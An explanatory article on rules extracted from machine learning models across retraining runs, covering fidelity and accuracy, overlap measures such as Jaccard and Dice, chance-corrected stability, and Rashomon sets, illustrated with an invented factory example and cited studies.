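# Learned rules that differ between training runs: overlap, false positives and fit to the real problem

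## What is a learned rule, and what changes when a model is retrained?

Machine learning fits a model to recorded cases so that it can predict the outcomes of new cases. Some models are if-then rules that a person can read. Others, especially neural networks, consist of thousands or billions of numbers, and since the late 1980s researchers have built methods that derive readable rules from them. People want learned models to get a task done and to understand the domain the data came from. Craven (1996) called these two purposes performance and discovery in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*.

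Retraining the same model, or extracting rules from it again, often produces a different set of rules with about the same accuracy. Either set will do for prediction, but someone who wants to know why the outcome occurs now has two explanations, and some of the rules in them may reflect only a particular sample, way of keeping records or random starting point.

### Rules, rule sets and trees

An invented factory runs 1,000 machines of one type. A machine fails when it is both hot and overloaded, or when its bearing is worn, and for no other reason. For each machine, the factory records the motor temperature, load, bearing condition, cooling fan speed, the day it was built, casing colour, whether an inspector has hung a tag on it, and whether it failed during the year. That year, 60 machines were hot and overloaded and 40 others had a worn bearing, so 100 failed.

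A rule links one or more conditions on the inputs to an outcome, such as IF hot AND overloaded THEN failure. A condition is a test on one input, such as a motor temperature above 90 degrees. A rule's coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy its conditions, and its confidence is the share of covered cases that have the outcome. The example rule covers 60 of 1,000 machines, and all 60 failed, so its coverage is 6 per cent and its confidence is 100 per cent. If inspectors tagged 50 of the machines and 40 of those failed, the rule IF tag THEN failure would have a coverage of 5 per cent and a confidence of 80 per cent.

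A rule set contains all the rules that one training run or one extraction yields, in no particular order. One machine may satisfy several of them, so the set needs a convention for combining them, for instance that one matching rule is enough to predict failure. In a rule list, order matters because the first rule whose conditions hold decides the case, so every rule after the first has the unwritten condition that none of the rules above it applied.

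A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in predictions. Every path from the top of the tree to a prediction translates into an if-then rule (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019, *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*). If the factory's tree tested the bearing first, one path would be "bearing not worn AND hot AND overloaded", which has one more condition than the rule above. The extra condition comes from the order of the tests, and it makes two descriptions of the same failures look different.

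### Two ways to get rules out of a neural network

When a program outputs a rule set, a rule list or a tree, the rules are the model. A neural network has no explicit rules. It consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Rule extraction derives rules from the trained network. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on such methods and groups the methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. "Decompositional" methods use the weights, "pedagogical" methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, and a few "eclectic" methods combine the two approaches.

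Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, give an example of reading the weights that is small enough to check by hand. Their network predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Each of these words stands for 1 if it is true of the tomato and 0 if not, and two inner units compute:

n₁ = max(0, 4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = max(0, 3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

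The output is "ripe" whenever n₁ + n₂ − 1 is zero or more. For a red tomato of medium size, n₁ is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and n₂ is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the total is 1 and the output is "ripe". A big red tomato gives the same numbers. Every other combination leaves both units at zero and the total at −1. The network is therefore equivalent to two rules, IF red AND medium THEN ripe and IF red AND big THEN ripe, with "not ripe" for everything else. Lal and Mithal's algorithm extracts such rules from larger networks, provided that the inputs fall into categories, and its rules agree with the network on every possible input.

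Finding rules this exact takes a great deal of search. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe an older approach that looks for every combination of incoming links strong enough to switch a given unit on. The number of combinations doubles with each extra link, so practical versions cut the search short. Their own method groups links of similar weight, drops the groups that hardly affect the unit, and writes rules of the form "if 3 of these 4 conditions hold". They warn that extracted rules can miss cases to which the network assigns the outcome and include cases to which it does not, mostly because the rules leave out many weak links whose effects add up.

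Black-box extraction derives rules from a network's answers without using its weights. Craven's program Trepan submits cases to the trained network, collects the answers and grows a decision tree that reproduces them. Schaaf and colleagues use a simpler version. They replace the recorded outcomes in the training cases with the network's predictions and fit a tree to the result. Both methods fit the tree to the network's answers, including any wrong ones.

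### Accuracy and fidelity

Extracted rules therefore have two things to match. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes h(x) for the correct answer in case x, N(x) for the network's answer and R(x) for the answer of the extracted rules (the letters here are simplified), and defines over a set of test cases:

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Fidelity is how often the extracted rules agree with the network, and accuracy is how often they are right. Suppose a network trained on the factory's records predicts failure for every machine with an inspection tag, and an extraction method returns the rule IF tag THEN failure. At a second factory, inspectors tag every machine after checking it, and one machine in ten fails. The network and the rule both predict failure for every machine there, so the rule has a fidelity of 100 per cent but an accuracy of 10 per cent.

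*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) formally defines an extracted rule as a statement of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that if the input x has property φ, the network's output N(x) has property ψ. The formula includes the network's output but not the real outcome.

Zhou shows that fidelity and accuracy can also conflict. When the network gets a test case wrong, rules that copy the error gain fidelity and lose accuracy, and rules that correct it do the reverse. He concludes that people who want a good readable predictor should ignore fidelity, and that people who want to know how the network works should ignore accuracy. For someone who wants facts about machines, fidelity is at best a step toward them, because a faithful rule repeats the network's errors. Such a rule may not even show how the network reaches its answers. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable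 Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity (agreement in predictions) from internal fidelity (agreement in the decision process), and notes that the latter is hard to assess.

### What can differ between two runs

A training run is one complete fitting of a model, with its own random choices. In a neural network, the most familiar of these is the set of starting weights. Training improves the weights step by step, and different starting weights can lead to different networks that fit the data about equally well. The order of the training cases also matters, because each small batch shifts the weights a little. Reseeding means training again on the same data with new random choices of this kind.

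Resampling changes the training data. The model trains on a different random part of the cases, or on a "bootstrap" sample, a random draw with replacement from the original cases, in which some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The stability test in *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) uses ten bootstrap samples and compares the features that appear in the explanations.

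The extraction step can also change the rules. Wurm points out that many extraction methods use heuristics with a random element, so the same network can give different rules from one extraction to the next. *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018) compared rule sets from different settings of one extractor and found that the settings matter too. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) isolates the effect of repeating the extraction, because its system takes rules from a fixed text, 90 paragraphs of lending policy, rather than from a trained network. Five repetitions gave 34 to 36 rules each and 37 distinct rules in all. The results were stable, with 33 rules appearing every time, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. The other four appeared in only some repetitions, although the text and the system stayed the same.

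### Three runs at the factory

Suppose the factory's program tries combinations of conditions in random order for a fixed time. It keeps a rule if its confidence is at least 80 per cent, unless a rule it already holds covers the same machines. Three runs on the same 1,000 records give these results:

- Run 1: hot AND overloaded; worn bearing; inspection tag.
- Run 2: fan at full speed AND overloaded; worn bearing; inspection tag.
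- Run 3: the three rules of run 1, and built on Monday AND blue casing.

If one matching rule is enough to predict failure, each run catches all 100 failures and gives false alarms for the ten tagged machines that kept running. All three runs are 99 per cent accurate on the records, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one set of rules to another. But the five distinct rules relate to the machines in quite different ways.

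A *reflective rule* states a link between conditions and an outcome that holds in the real problem, beyond the data set and the trained model. Here the real problem covers all machines of this type, wherever they run and whoever inspects them. A rule can be reflective in two grades. In the weaker grade, it predicts the outcome, so machines across the population that meet its conditions fail. In the stronger grade, the link also survives an intervention, so the outcome changes when someone changes the condition by hand. If someone cools a hot, overloaded machine or replaces a worn bearing, the machine keeps running as long as the other cause is absent, so both of those rules reach the stronger grade.

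The fan rule meets only the weaker one. The fan speeds up when the motor is hot, so "fan at full speed AND overloaded" picks out the same 60 machines as "hot AND overloaded", and the two rules will keep matching wherever the fan control works. But switching the fan to full speed on a cool machine does not break it, and stopping the fan on a hot machine does not save it. The fan rule is a *substitute rule*, meaning one that uses a correlated stand-in for the condition that matters. An engineer can use it to trigger a warning light, but acting on it to reduce failures would do harm.

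The Monday rule is a *false-positive rule*, meaning that the program accepted it because of a chance pattern in the sample. Five blue machines in the records date from a Monday, and all five happened to fail, some from heat and load and some from worn bearings. The rule's confidence is therefore 100 per cent, higher than that of the tag rule. In the population, one in ten such machines fails, the same rate as for other machines, so the rule would add four or five false alarms among the next thousand machines.

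The tag rule reflects a real link rather than chance, because inspectors tag machines they already suspect, and their suspicions are mostly right. New records from the same factory would confirm it. But the link comes from the inspectors' habits, so it disappears in the second factory, where every machine gets a tag. A rule whose link is real in the data but comes from how people gathered, recorded or labelled them is an *artefact rule*. The border with substitute rules is not always sharp, because the fan and the tag both stand in for something else. The difference is that the machine's own working ties the fan to the heat, while only an office routine ties the tag to the failure. The term *spurious rule* covers both false-positive and artefact rules.

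| Conditions for failure | Runs | Kind | Predicts in the population | Survives an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot AND overloaded | 1, 3 | reflective | yes | yes |
| worn bearing | 1, 2, 3 | reflective | yes | yes |
| fan at full speed AND overloaded | 2 | substitute | yes | no |
| inspection tag | 1, 2, 3 | artefact | no | no |
| built on Monday AND blue casing | 3 | false-positive | no | no |

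### Same rules, or same answers?

The literature on rule extraction has had a criterion for retraining since the 1990s. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four measures of the quality of extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. "Consistency" sounds like a demand that retraining should yield similar rules. The criterion asks for something weaker. As Zhou and Schaaf and colleagues both restate it, extraction is consistent if the rules from different training sessions "produce the same classifications of test examples". El Mekkaoui and colleagues also define it by the predictions, and so does *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*. Schaaf and colleagues turn it into a formula for S training sessions, where Rᵢ is the rule set or tree from session i:

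consistency = Prob[R₁(x) = R₂(x) = … = R_S(x)]

By this measure, runs 1 and 2 at the factory are perfectly consistent, because they give the same answer for every machine with a working fan. But they attribute 60 of the 100 failures to different conditions.

Other authors apply "consistency" to the rules themselves. Johansson, König and Niklasson (2007), in *Inconsistency*, describe it as the demand for "similar rules every time" on the same problem, and argue that researchers overvalue it. *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (2019) uses the word for the similarity of explanations from two models trained on the same data, and adds that a low value is not necessarily a fault, because the models may have extracted different valid patterns. Wurm uses "consistent" in the logical sense, for rules that do not contradict each other. A reported consistency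 of 0.9 can therefore mean different things depending on the definition used.

Rules extracted from retrained networks can fall badly short of even the weaker requirement that they give the same answers. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks per setting from random starting weights, with a penalty that made each network easier for a small decision tree to imitate, and extracted a tree from each. Across four data sets and several penalty strengths, the share of test cases on which all ten trees agreed ranged from 0.52 to 1.00. The lowest value came from a strong penalty on a standard data set of 8,124 mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous, even though the trees' fidelity to their networks was 1.00 after rounding. With the weakest penalty on the same data, all ten trees agreed, and their fidelity was 0.98.

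Schaaf and colleagues offer two explanations for low consistency. The networks differ because their starting weights differ, and decision trees are unstable, since changing one test near the top alters everything below it. For the mushrooms, the instability of trees cannot explain much. A fidelity that rounds to 1.00 means that each tree disagrees with its network, on average, in at most one case in 200. These mismatches could make ten trees disagree with one another on up to about 5 per cent of cases, but they disagreed on 48 per cent. If the fidelity figures hold for the same test cases, most of the disagreement among the trees came from disagreement among the networks.

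## How much do the rule sets of different training runs overlap?

Published figures for the overlap range from about a tenth of the rules to nearly all of them. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers decide that two rules are the same and in how many candidate rules there were to choose from, and has little to do with retraining.

### Counting shared rules

For two rule sets A and B, the Jaccard index divides the number of rules they share by the number of distinct rules in the two sets together:

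J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Dice-Sørensen coefficient divides twice the number of shared rules by the sum of the two set sizes:

D(A, B) = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Jaccard index and the Dice coefficient are both 0 when two rule sets have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. At the factory, runs 1 and 2 share the bearing rule and the tag rule and have four distinct rules between them, so the Jaccard index is 2/4 = 0.50 and the Dice coefficient is 4/6 = 0.67.

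| Runs compared | Shared rules | Distinct rules | Jaccard | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Mean of the three pairs | | | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The Dice coefficient (D) is always higher than the Jaccard index (J) unless both are 0 or 1, because D = 2J/(1 + J). A Jaccard index of 0.55 in one paper and a Dice coefficient of 0.70 in another may therefore describe equally stable methods. The choice of measure matters less when ranking methods. *MOSS* (2025), which proposes a way of learning stable rule sets, found that switching from Dice to Jaccard hardly changed its comparison between algorithms.

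### What exact matching misses

Both formulas need a test for whether two rules are the same. The simplest is an exact match, which requires the same conditions and the same outcome. Suppose one run at the factory returns "temperature above 90 degrees AND overloaded" and another returns "temperature above 92 degrees AND overloaded". If no machine in the records ran between 90 and 92 degrees, the two rules cover the same machines, but an exact match counts them as different. Two runs whose rules all contain numerical thresholds can therefore have a Jaccard index of zero even when their rules are almost the same.

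Logic causes a similar problem. "Hot AND overloaded" and "NOT (cool OR normally loaded)" are one condition in two wordings, and two decision trees can apply the same tests in a different order. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, object to edit distances between trees for this reason, since such distances treat logically equivalent trees as different. Their own measure turns a tree into a collection of paths and records, for each path, the range of values it allows for every input. The order of the tests then drops out. For two paths p and q, with u and l for the upper and lower limits of an input, the distance is:

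d(p, q) = Σ (|uₚ − u_q| + |lₚ − l_q|) / (2 × full range of the input) + category mismatches + λ if the predictions differ

The first sum runs over the numerical inputs. For an input with categories, the mismatch is the fraction of its categories that only one of the two paths allows. The constant λ sets how heavily a difference in prediction counts. The distance between two trees comes from the best pairing of their paths.

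If motor temperatures at the factory range from 20 to 120 degrees, the rules with thresholds of 90 and 92 are (0 + 2)/200 = 0.01 apart, which is suitably close. The heat rule and the fan rule are 0.85 apart, even though they pick out the same 60 machines. Temperature adds 70/200 = 0.35 because only the heat rule restricts it, and the fan setting adds 0.50 because the fan rule excludes one of the two settings. The formula compares the ranges that the rules allow and does not account for which combinations of values occur in practice.

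Bertsimas and Digalakis consider a hospital that trains a decision tree on a small set of patients, retrains it when more records arrive, and gets a quite different tree, which undermines physicians' trust. On six health-care problems, their method of selecting stable trees improved stability by 38 per cent on average, by their own measure, and reduced predictive power by 4.6 per cent. So a good part of the change between retrained trees can be avoided with a small loss of predictive power, at least in these data sets.

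To catch pairs such as heat and fan, one can apply the Jaccard formula to cov(r) and cov(q), the sets of cases that two rules r and q cover:

s(r, q) = |cov(r) ∩ cov(q)| / |cov(r) ∪ cov(q)|

For the heat rule and the fan rule, s is 60/60 = 1. If two rules count as the same whenever they predict the same outcome and s is at least 0.9, runs 1 and 2 match completely, and each shares three of four distinct rules with run 3. The mean Jaccard index then rises from 0.55 to 0.83. The Monday rule still has no match. It covers five machines and every other rule covers at least 40, so its similarity to any of them is at most about 0.1.

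A one-sided version of the test suits rules that differ in how specific they are. *GuideR* (Sikora, Wróbel and Gudyś, 2018), a paper on user-guided rule learning, describes earlier work by Chen and Liu in which a user writes down the rules they expect. A learned rule counts as consistent with an expected one if both predict the same class and the learned rule covers a subset of the expected rule's cases. By this test, the tree path "bearing not worn AND hot AND overloaded" is consistent with "hot AND overloaded", though an exact-match test would reject it.

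Coverage matching depends on the records at hand, and it treats a substitute rule, such as the fan rule, as the same as the rule it replaces. This hides a difference that matters to someone looking for causes, but for someone who wants predictions, exact matching makes retraining look more disruptive than it is. The choice of measure also matters in feature selection, where the question is which inputs an algorithm picks rather than which rules. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several measures on all 16,384 ways of choosing two subsets from seven inputs. The measures that give credit for picking a similar input differ strongly from the one that does not.

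### How much overlap would chance produce?

Two runs that picked their rules at random would still share some. If each picks 30 rules from 1,000 candidates, every rule in one set has a 3 per cent chance of being in the other, so the sets share 0.9 rules on average. The Jaccard index is then about 0.9/59.1, or 0.015, which is negligible. With 100 candidates, the sets share nine rules on average and the index is about 0.18. With only 40 candidates, they share 22.5 rules and the index is about 0.60, which would look like a good result in a paper even though it is due entirely to chance.

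Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, address this problem for selected inputs. They found at least 15 different stability measures in the literature and worry that researchers may choose whichever one makes their algorithm look best. They argue that a measure should work for sets of any size, fall as selection becomes more variable, stay between fixed bounds, reach its maximum only when all sets are identical, and have a constant expected value when selection is random. Jaccard and Dice meet all of these requirements except the last. For random sets of equal size, the expected Dice coefficient is the share of candidates that each run selects, so it rises as the sets grow.

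The measure they propose meets all five. It carries over to rules if each candidate rule takes the place of a candidate input. Let M be the number of runs, d the number of candidate rules, k the average size of a rule set, and p the selection frequency of a rule, meaning the share of runs in which it appears. The variance of that rule's selection is

s² = M/(M − 1) × p(1 − p)

and the stability is

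Φ = 1 − (average of s² over all d candidates) / [(k/d)(1 − k/d)]

The numerator measures how much selection changes from run to run. The denominator is the numerator's expected value if each run had drawn a random set of the same size as its actual set. Identical sets give Φ = 1 and random sets give about 0. Nogueira and colleagues also prove that the average number of rules shared by two runs equals k minus the sum of the variances, so the average overlap between pairs of runs can be calculated from how often each rule is selected.

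At the factory, the bearing rule and the tag rule appear in every run, so their variance is zero. The heat rule appears in two of the three runs, and the fan and Monday rules appear in one each. These three rules each have a variance of 3/2 × 2/9 = 1/3, so the variances sum to 1. The rule sets average 10/3 rules, so two runs should share 10/3 − 1 = 7/3 rules on average, which matches the average of the actual shared counts of 2, 3 and 2.

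Calculating Φ also requires the number of candidate rules, which is open to dispute. The five rules use seven different conditions. If the program considered each condition alone and in pairs, it had 28 candidates, and Φ is 0.66. If an analyst counts only the five rules that turned up in some run, Φ is 0.10. With thousands of candidates, Φ approaches 0.70. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from research on agreement between human raters, in which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. On that scale, the overlap between the same three runs is either poor or fairly good, depending on how the candidates are counted. When an algorithm selects inputs, the number of candidates, d, is the number of columns in the data. The number of possible rules depends on how many conditions a rule may combine and how finely the program divides numerical values, so a chance-corrected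 overlap of rule sets means little without the number of candidates.

### Eight agents on two control tasks

The most detailed recent measurement of rule overlap comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. In the single-author preprint *Auditability Is Not One Property* (September 2026), Liu trained eight agents on each of two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps, and each state consists of four numbers. In Acrobot, the agent chooses among three actions to swing a two-link arm up to a target height, and each state consists of six numbers. The eight agents for each task had the same design but different seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator. Each agent gathers its own training data, so changing the seed also changes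 the data, and the comparison mixes reseeding with something close to resampling.

Liu avoided the threshold problem by fixing the conditions in advance. Liu sampled states from agents that acted at random and used the sample to divide the range of each state variable into four bins. All eight agents shared these bins, which divide CartPole into 4⁴ = 256 cells and Acrobot into 4⁶ = 4,096. Sharing was necessary because, when each agent got its own bins, the edges differed by up to 0.157 units, so the same label could stand for different states.

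A rule in this study has the form IF the state is in this cell THEN take this action. Liu extracted the rules from the training records and kept a rule if the agent had taken the action at least eight times in that cell and on at least 70 per cent of its visits to it. An earlier trial with a 90 per cent threshold kept too few rules to be useful.

| | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules per agent | 100 to 145 | 77 to 303 |
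| Mean Jaccard index over all 28 pairs of agents | 0.557 | 0.096 |
| Cells with a rule in all eight sets | 38 | 2 |
| of these, with the same action in all eight | 38 | 0 |
| Cells with a rule in both sets, seeds 11 and 29 | 77 | 98 |
| of these, with conflicting actions | 0 | 77 |

The CartPole agents share more rules than they would by chance, but the raw Jaccard index of 0.557 makes the excess look larger than it is. At least one agent had a rule for 193 of the 256 cells, and the average agent had a rule for 59.7 per cent of those 193, or about 115. Two random sets of 115 cells would have a Jaccard index of about 0.43 if drawn from those 193 cells, or about 0.29 if drawn from all 256. These chance levels assume that agents choose the same action in every cell they share, which is nearly true, since the average agreement on shared cells is 99.9 per cent. Liu attributes this agreement to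 the coarse bins rather than to a common strategy. Under the formula of Nogueira and colleagues, the CartPole averages give a corrected stability of roughly 0.3 for the pool of 193 cells and 0.5 for all 256.

In Acrobot, the rule sets differ both in which cells they include and in which actions they recommend in the cells they share. Pairs of agents agreed in 45 per cent of their shared cells on average, compared with the third expected if each chose randomly among the three actions. The agents with seeds 11 and 29 agreed in only 21 of 98 shared cells, or 21 per cent.

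These results are limited evidence about how much equally good models overlap. When the eight Acrobot agents always took the action they rated most probable, every one of them scored −500, the worst possible result. An overlap of 0.096 is unsurprising among agents that had not learned the task, and successful agents might well share more. Of the eight CartPole agents, four reached the maximum of 500 steps in their individual tests, and the other four managed between 130 and about 200. The mean overlap of 0.557 covers all 28 pairs, including those with weaker agents.

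### Similar rules, different actions

Liu also tested whether agents with similar rules behave alike. The CartPole agents with seeds 11 and 29 have a Jaccard index of 0.58 and do not conflict in any of their 77 shared cells. Liu compared the actions the two agents chose in 10,000 fresh states, 5,000 from new runs of each agent. They chose the same action in 51.4 per cent of the states, with a 95 per cent interval from 50.5 to 52.3. With only two actions available, this is close to the 50 per cent expected if both agents chose at random.

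Each agent pushed almost entirely in one direction in the states that the other had visited. In the 5,000 states from agent 29, agent 11 chose the same push 4,994 times, while agent 29 divided its pushes almost evenly between left and right. In the 5,000 states from agent 11, agent 29 pushed the other way every time, while agent 11 divided its pushes almost evenly. A constant choice matches an even split about half the time, so the agents could agree in about half the states without choosing at random. Plausibly, each agent keeps the cart and pole in its own region, where the other agent would push steadily in one direction. Liu offers the difference in visited states as one mechanism, without claiming that it is the only one.

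The bins are one possible reason why two agents whose rules never conflict can act so differently. Liu took the bin edges from agents that acted at random and soon dropped the pole, but a competent agent stays close to the balance point and may spend most of its time in a few cells. Within a cell, two agents can favor the same action on average and still choose different actions in most individual states. Liu mentions this explanation but doesn't establish whether it is correct.

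The Jaccard index and the 51.4 per cent may also describe different behaviour of the same networks. The rules come from the training records. During training, an agent draws its actions at random according to its current probabilities, which change over the 300 practice rounds. The records therefore mix the finished agent's actions with those of its less skilled earlier versions. The agreement test seems to use only the finished agent's most probable action. Liu defines the policy under audit that way, and a choice repeated 5,000 times out of 5,000 fits this reading, but Liu does not state this outright when describing the test.

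Another experiment in the preprint shows that the mismatch can greatly affect a policy's score. Liu merged the eight Acrobot rule sets into one policy that follows the rule with the highest confidence when rules conflict, and it scored −443. Liu then rebuilt the rules from the same records, replacing each recorded action with the one that the trained network rates most probable, and the merged policy scored −142. On CartPole, the same change slightly lowered the score, from 206 to 191. The mismatch is therefore a less likely explanation for the result of the agreement test, which used CartPole, but it remains possible. The preprint gives no Jaccard index for the rebuilt rule sets, but someone could compute it from the code and training records that Liu has published.

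Finally, agent 11 balanced the pole for the full 500 steps, while agent 29 balanced it for about 131. Agents that differ this much in skill may well disagree, so comparing two of the four agents that reached 500 steps would be more informative.

Liu's evidence shows that shared rules do not guarantee shared behaviour, but it does not support Liu's broader conclusion that rule overlap carries no information about behavioural agreement. Liu reports agreement for only one of the 28 pairs, which has high overlap and low agreement. Showing that the two are unrelated would require both figures for many pairs. Low overlap does not guarantee different behaviour either. Runs 1 and 2 at the factory have a Jaccard index of only 0.50 but give the same answer for every machine with a working fan. Papers on how much retraining changed a model should therefore report both overlap and agreement.

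### Different rules from the same model

Two rule sets can differ even when they come from the same model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studies model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to follow a known rule, here one for yes-or-no decisions about cars. An automated agent examines a model and writes down the rule it infers. On a model with a simple rule, all five runs of the agent gave the correct answer in slightly different words. On a model whose rule combined fuel economy, interior and horsepower, none of the five runs recovered the whole rule. Three named interior and price, one named interior and two wrong attributes, and one named only fuel economy. The accuracy of these answers ranged from 0.47 to 0.87.

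Exact matching is so strict that it would record no overlap between two of the answers that named interior and price, even though they are similar. Both predict yes for cloth interiors up to a price of about 80,000. For leather, one sets a price range of 25,000 to 55,000 and the other 25,000 to 60,000. Their accuracies are 0.76 and 0.77.

If repeated extraction alone changes the rules this much, a comparison of retrained models needs the overlap between two extractions from the same model as a control. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) includes such a control for sets of training prompts, which researchers sort by how difficult they are for a language model. The sets had a Jaccard index of 0.751 across independently trained models and 0.798 when the same model was measured twice. Disagreement (one minus the index) was therefore 0.249 between models and 0.202 within one, so repeated measurement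 of a fixed model reproduced about 81 per cent of the apparent difference between training runs. These figures concern prompts, and the share could be quite different for a rule extractor. Liu's procedure, for example, counts actions in a fixed record and always returns the same rules for the same record.

Extraction can also be nearly repeatable. For the system that extracted lending rules from a fixed policy text, the rule sets from any two repetitions had a Jaccard index of at least 33/37, or 0.89.

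### Spread in accuracy is not overlap

Some studies of retraining use the word "stability" for something else. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Kifer and colleagues trained 3,600 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep an internal state. They used four types of network and ten seeds. The networks learned to tell valid strings from invalid ones in eleven artificial languages, of which seven were simple (the Tomita grammars) and four required balanced brackets (the Dyck languages).

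They extracted finite automata from each network in two ways. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table of moves between them. Each entry in the table is a small rule, such as IF in state 3 AND the next symbol is 1 THEN go to state 5. Quantization groups similar internal states of the network and treats each group as one state of the automaton. L* builds an automaton by querying the network about strings and testing whether the automaton and the network are equivalent.

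Stability here means the standard deviation of test accuracy over the ten seeds. For the bracket languages, L* often had a standard deviation of 16 to 22 percentage points with two of the network types, compared with 5 to 15 for quantization. With a third type, O2RNN, the standard deviation was between 0.5 and 3 points for both methods. The size of the automata also varied. When networks were only partly trained, L* produced automata with more than 100 states for two of the simple languages, whereas quantization came very close to the correct number.

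A wide spread in these accuracy figures proves that the extracted rules differ, but a narrow spread doesn't prove that they are similar. If one automaton classifies 90 per cent of the test strings correctly and another 60 per cent, they must disagree on at least 30 per cent of the strings. But two automata that are each right 90 per cent of the time can fail on entirely different strings. An exact comparison would be possible in principle, because two automata accept the same strings if and only if their smallest equivalent versions are identical apart from the names of the states.

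The results below therefore do not form a single scale. The Jaccard index for the lending rules follows from the published counts.

| Source | What varied | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, CartPole | seed and the agent's own experience | Jaccard index of exact rules | 0.557 |
| Liu, Acrobot | seed and the agent's own experience | Jaccard index of exact rules | 0.096 |
| Liu, CartPole, one pair | seed and the agent's own experience | same action in fresh states | 51.4% |
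| Schaaf and colleagues | starting weights of ten networks | test cases on which all ten extracted trees agree | 0.52 to 1.00 |
| Dave and colleagues, bracket languages | seed | standard deviation of test accuracy | 0.5 to 3 points (O2RNN); often 16 to 22 (L* with two other types) |
| *How to train your model organism*, complex rule | extraction only | accuracy of the reported rule | 0.47 to 0.87 |
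| *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* | extraction only | Jaccard index of exact rules | at least 0.89 |
| *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* | training seed | Jaccard index of prompt sets | 0.751 |
| *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* | measurement only | Jaccard index of prompt sets | 0.798 |

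## Why do equally accurate runs yield different rules?

Two training runs can be equally accurate but learn different rules only if more than one rule set is accurate on the data. Most data sets allow a great many such rule sets, and small chance differences in training determine which one a run learns.

### Many rule sets within a small margin

The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, writes L(f) for the error of model f on the data, L* for the lowest error that any model of that kind achieves, and ε for the margin:

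Rashomon set = {f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

The statistician Leo Breiman took the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give contradictory but equally plausible accounts of a crime.

The five rules from the factory can form 31 different rule sets, leaving out the empty one. The best of them make no errors. With a margin of 1.5 percentage points, a rule set belongs to the Rashomon set if it contains the bearing rule and at least one of the heat and fan rules. It may also contain the tag rule, the Monday rule, both or neither. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 rule sets, including those of all three runs. (The count assumes that only 20 of the 40 tagged failures had a worn bearing, so the tag rule can't stand in for the bearing rule.)

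Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule-Set Models*, add a penalty for length. They score a rule set S by

f(S) = error of S + λ × number of rules in S

and include every rule set whose score is at or below a threshold, which can be the best score plus a margin. If λ is one percentage point per rule, the best score at the factory is 0.02, and only five of the twelve rule sets stay within 1.5 points of it. None of the five contains the tag rule, because that rule costs a point for its length and another for its ten false alarms. The fan rule and the Monday rule both survive, since neither causes an error in these records.

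Ciaperoni and colleagues also give a real example from COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants that researchers use to predict who will reoffend. Two of the rule sets in their Rashomon set are:

- More than three prior crimes, OR aged 18 to 25 (accuracy 0.65).
- More than three prior crimes, OR male with one to three prior crimes (accuracy 0.62).

Everyone else counts as unlikely to reoffend. The two sets share one of three distinct rules, so their Jaccard index is 0.33. The difference would matter to a court, because the first set counts youth against a defendant while the second counts being male. The sets also differ in statistical parity, measured here as the gap between racial groups in the share of people predicted to reoffend. This gap is 0.19 for the first set and 0.09 for the second.

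A three-point difference in accuracy is rather large for "equally good", given that the whole collection ranges from 0.56 to 0.65. But the problem remains with a stricter margin. Parikh cites an exhaustive search of small decision trees on the same data that found more than 1,000 trees within 1 per cent of the best, with different structures and inputs.

Models of different types can also reach the same accuracy by relying on different inputs. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several types of model to predict loan defaults from 23 features of applicants' credit histories. They shuffled the values of one input among the applicants and measured how much each model's loss (its penalty for wrong predictions) rose.

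| Model | Accuracy | External risk score shuffled | Recent credit inquiries shuffled | Revolving credit burden shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.727 | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | +2% | +2% | +23% |
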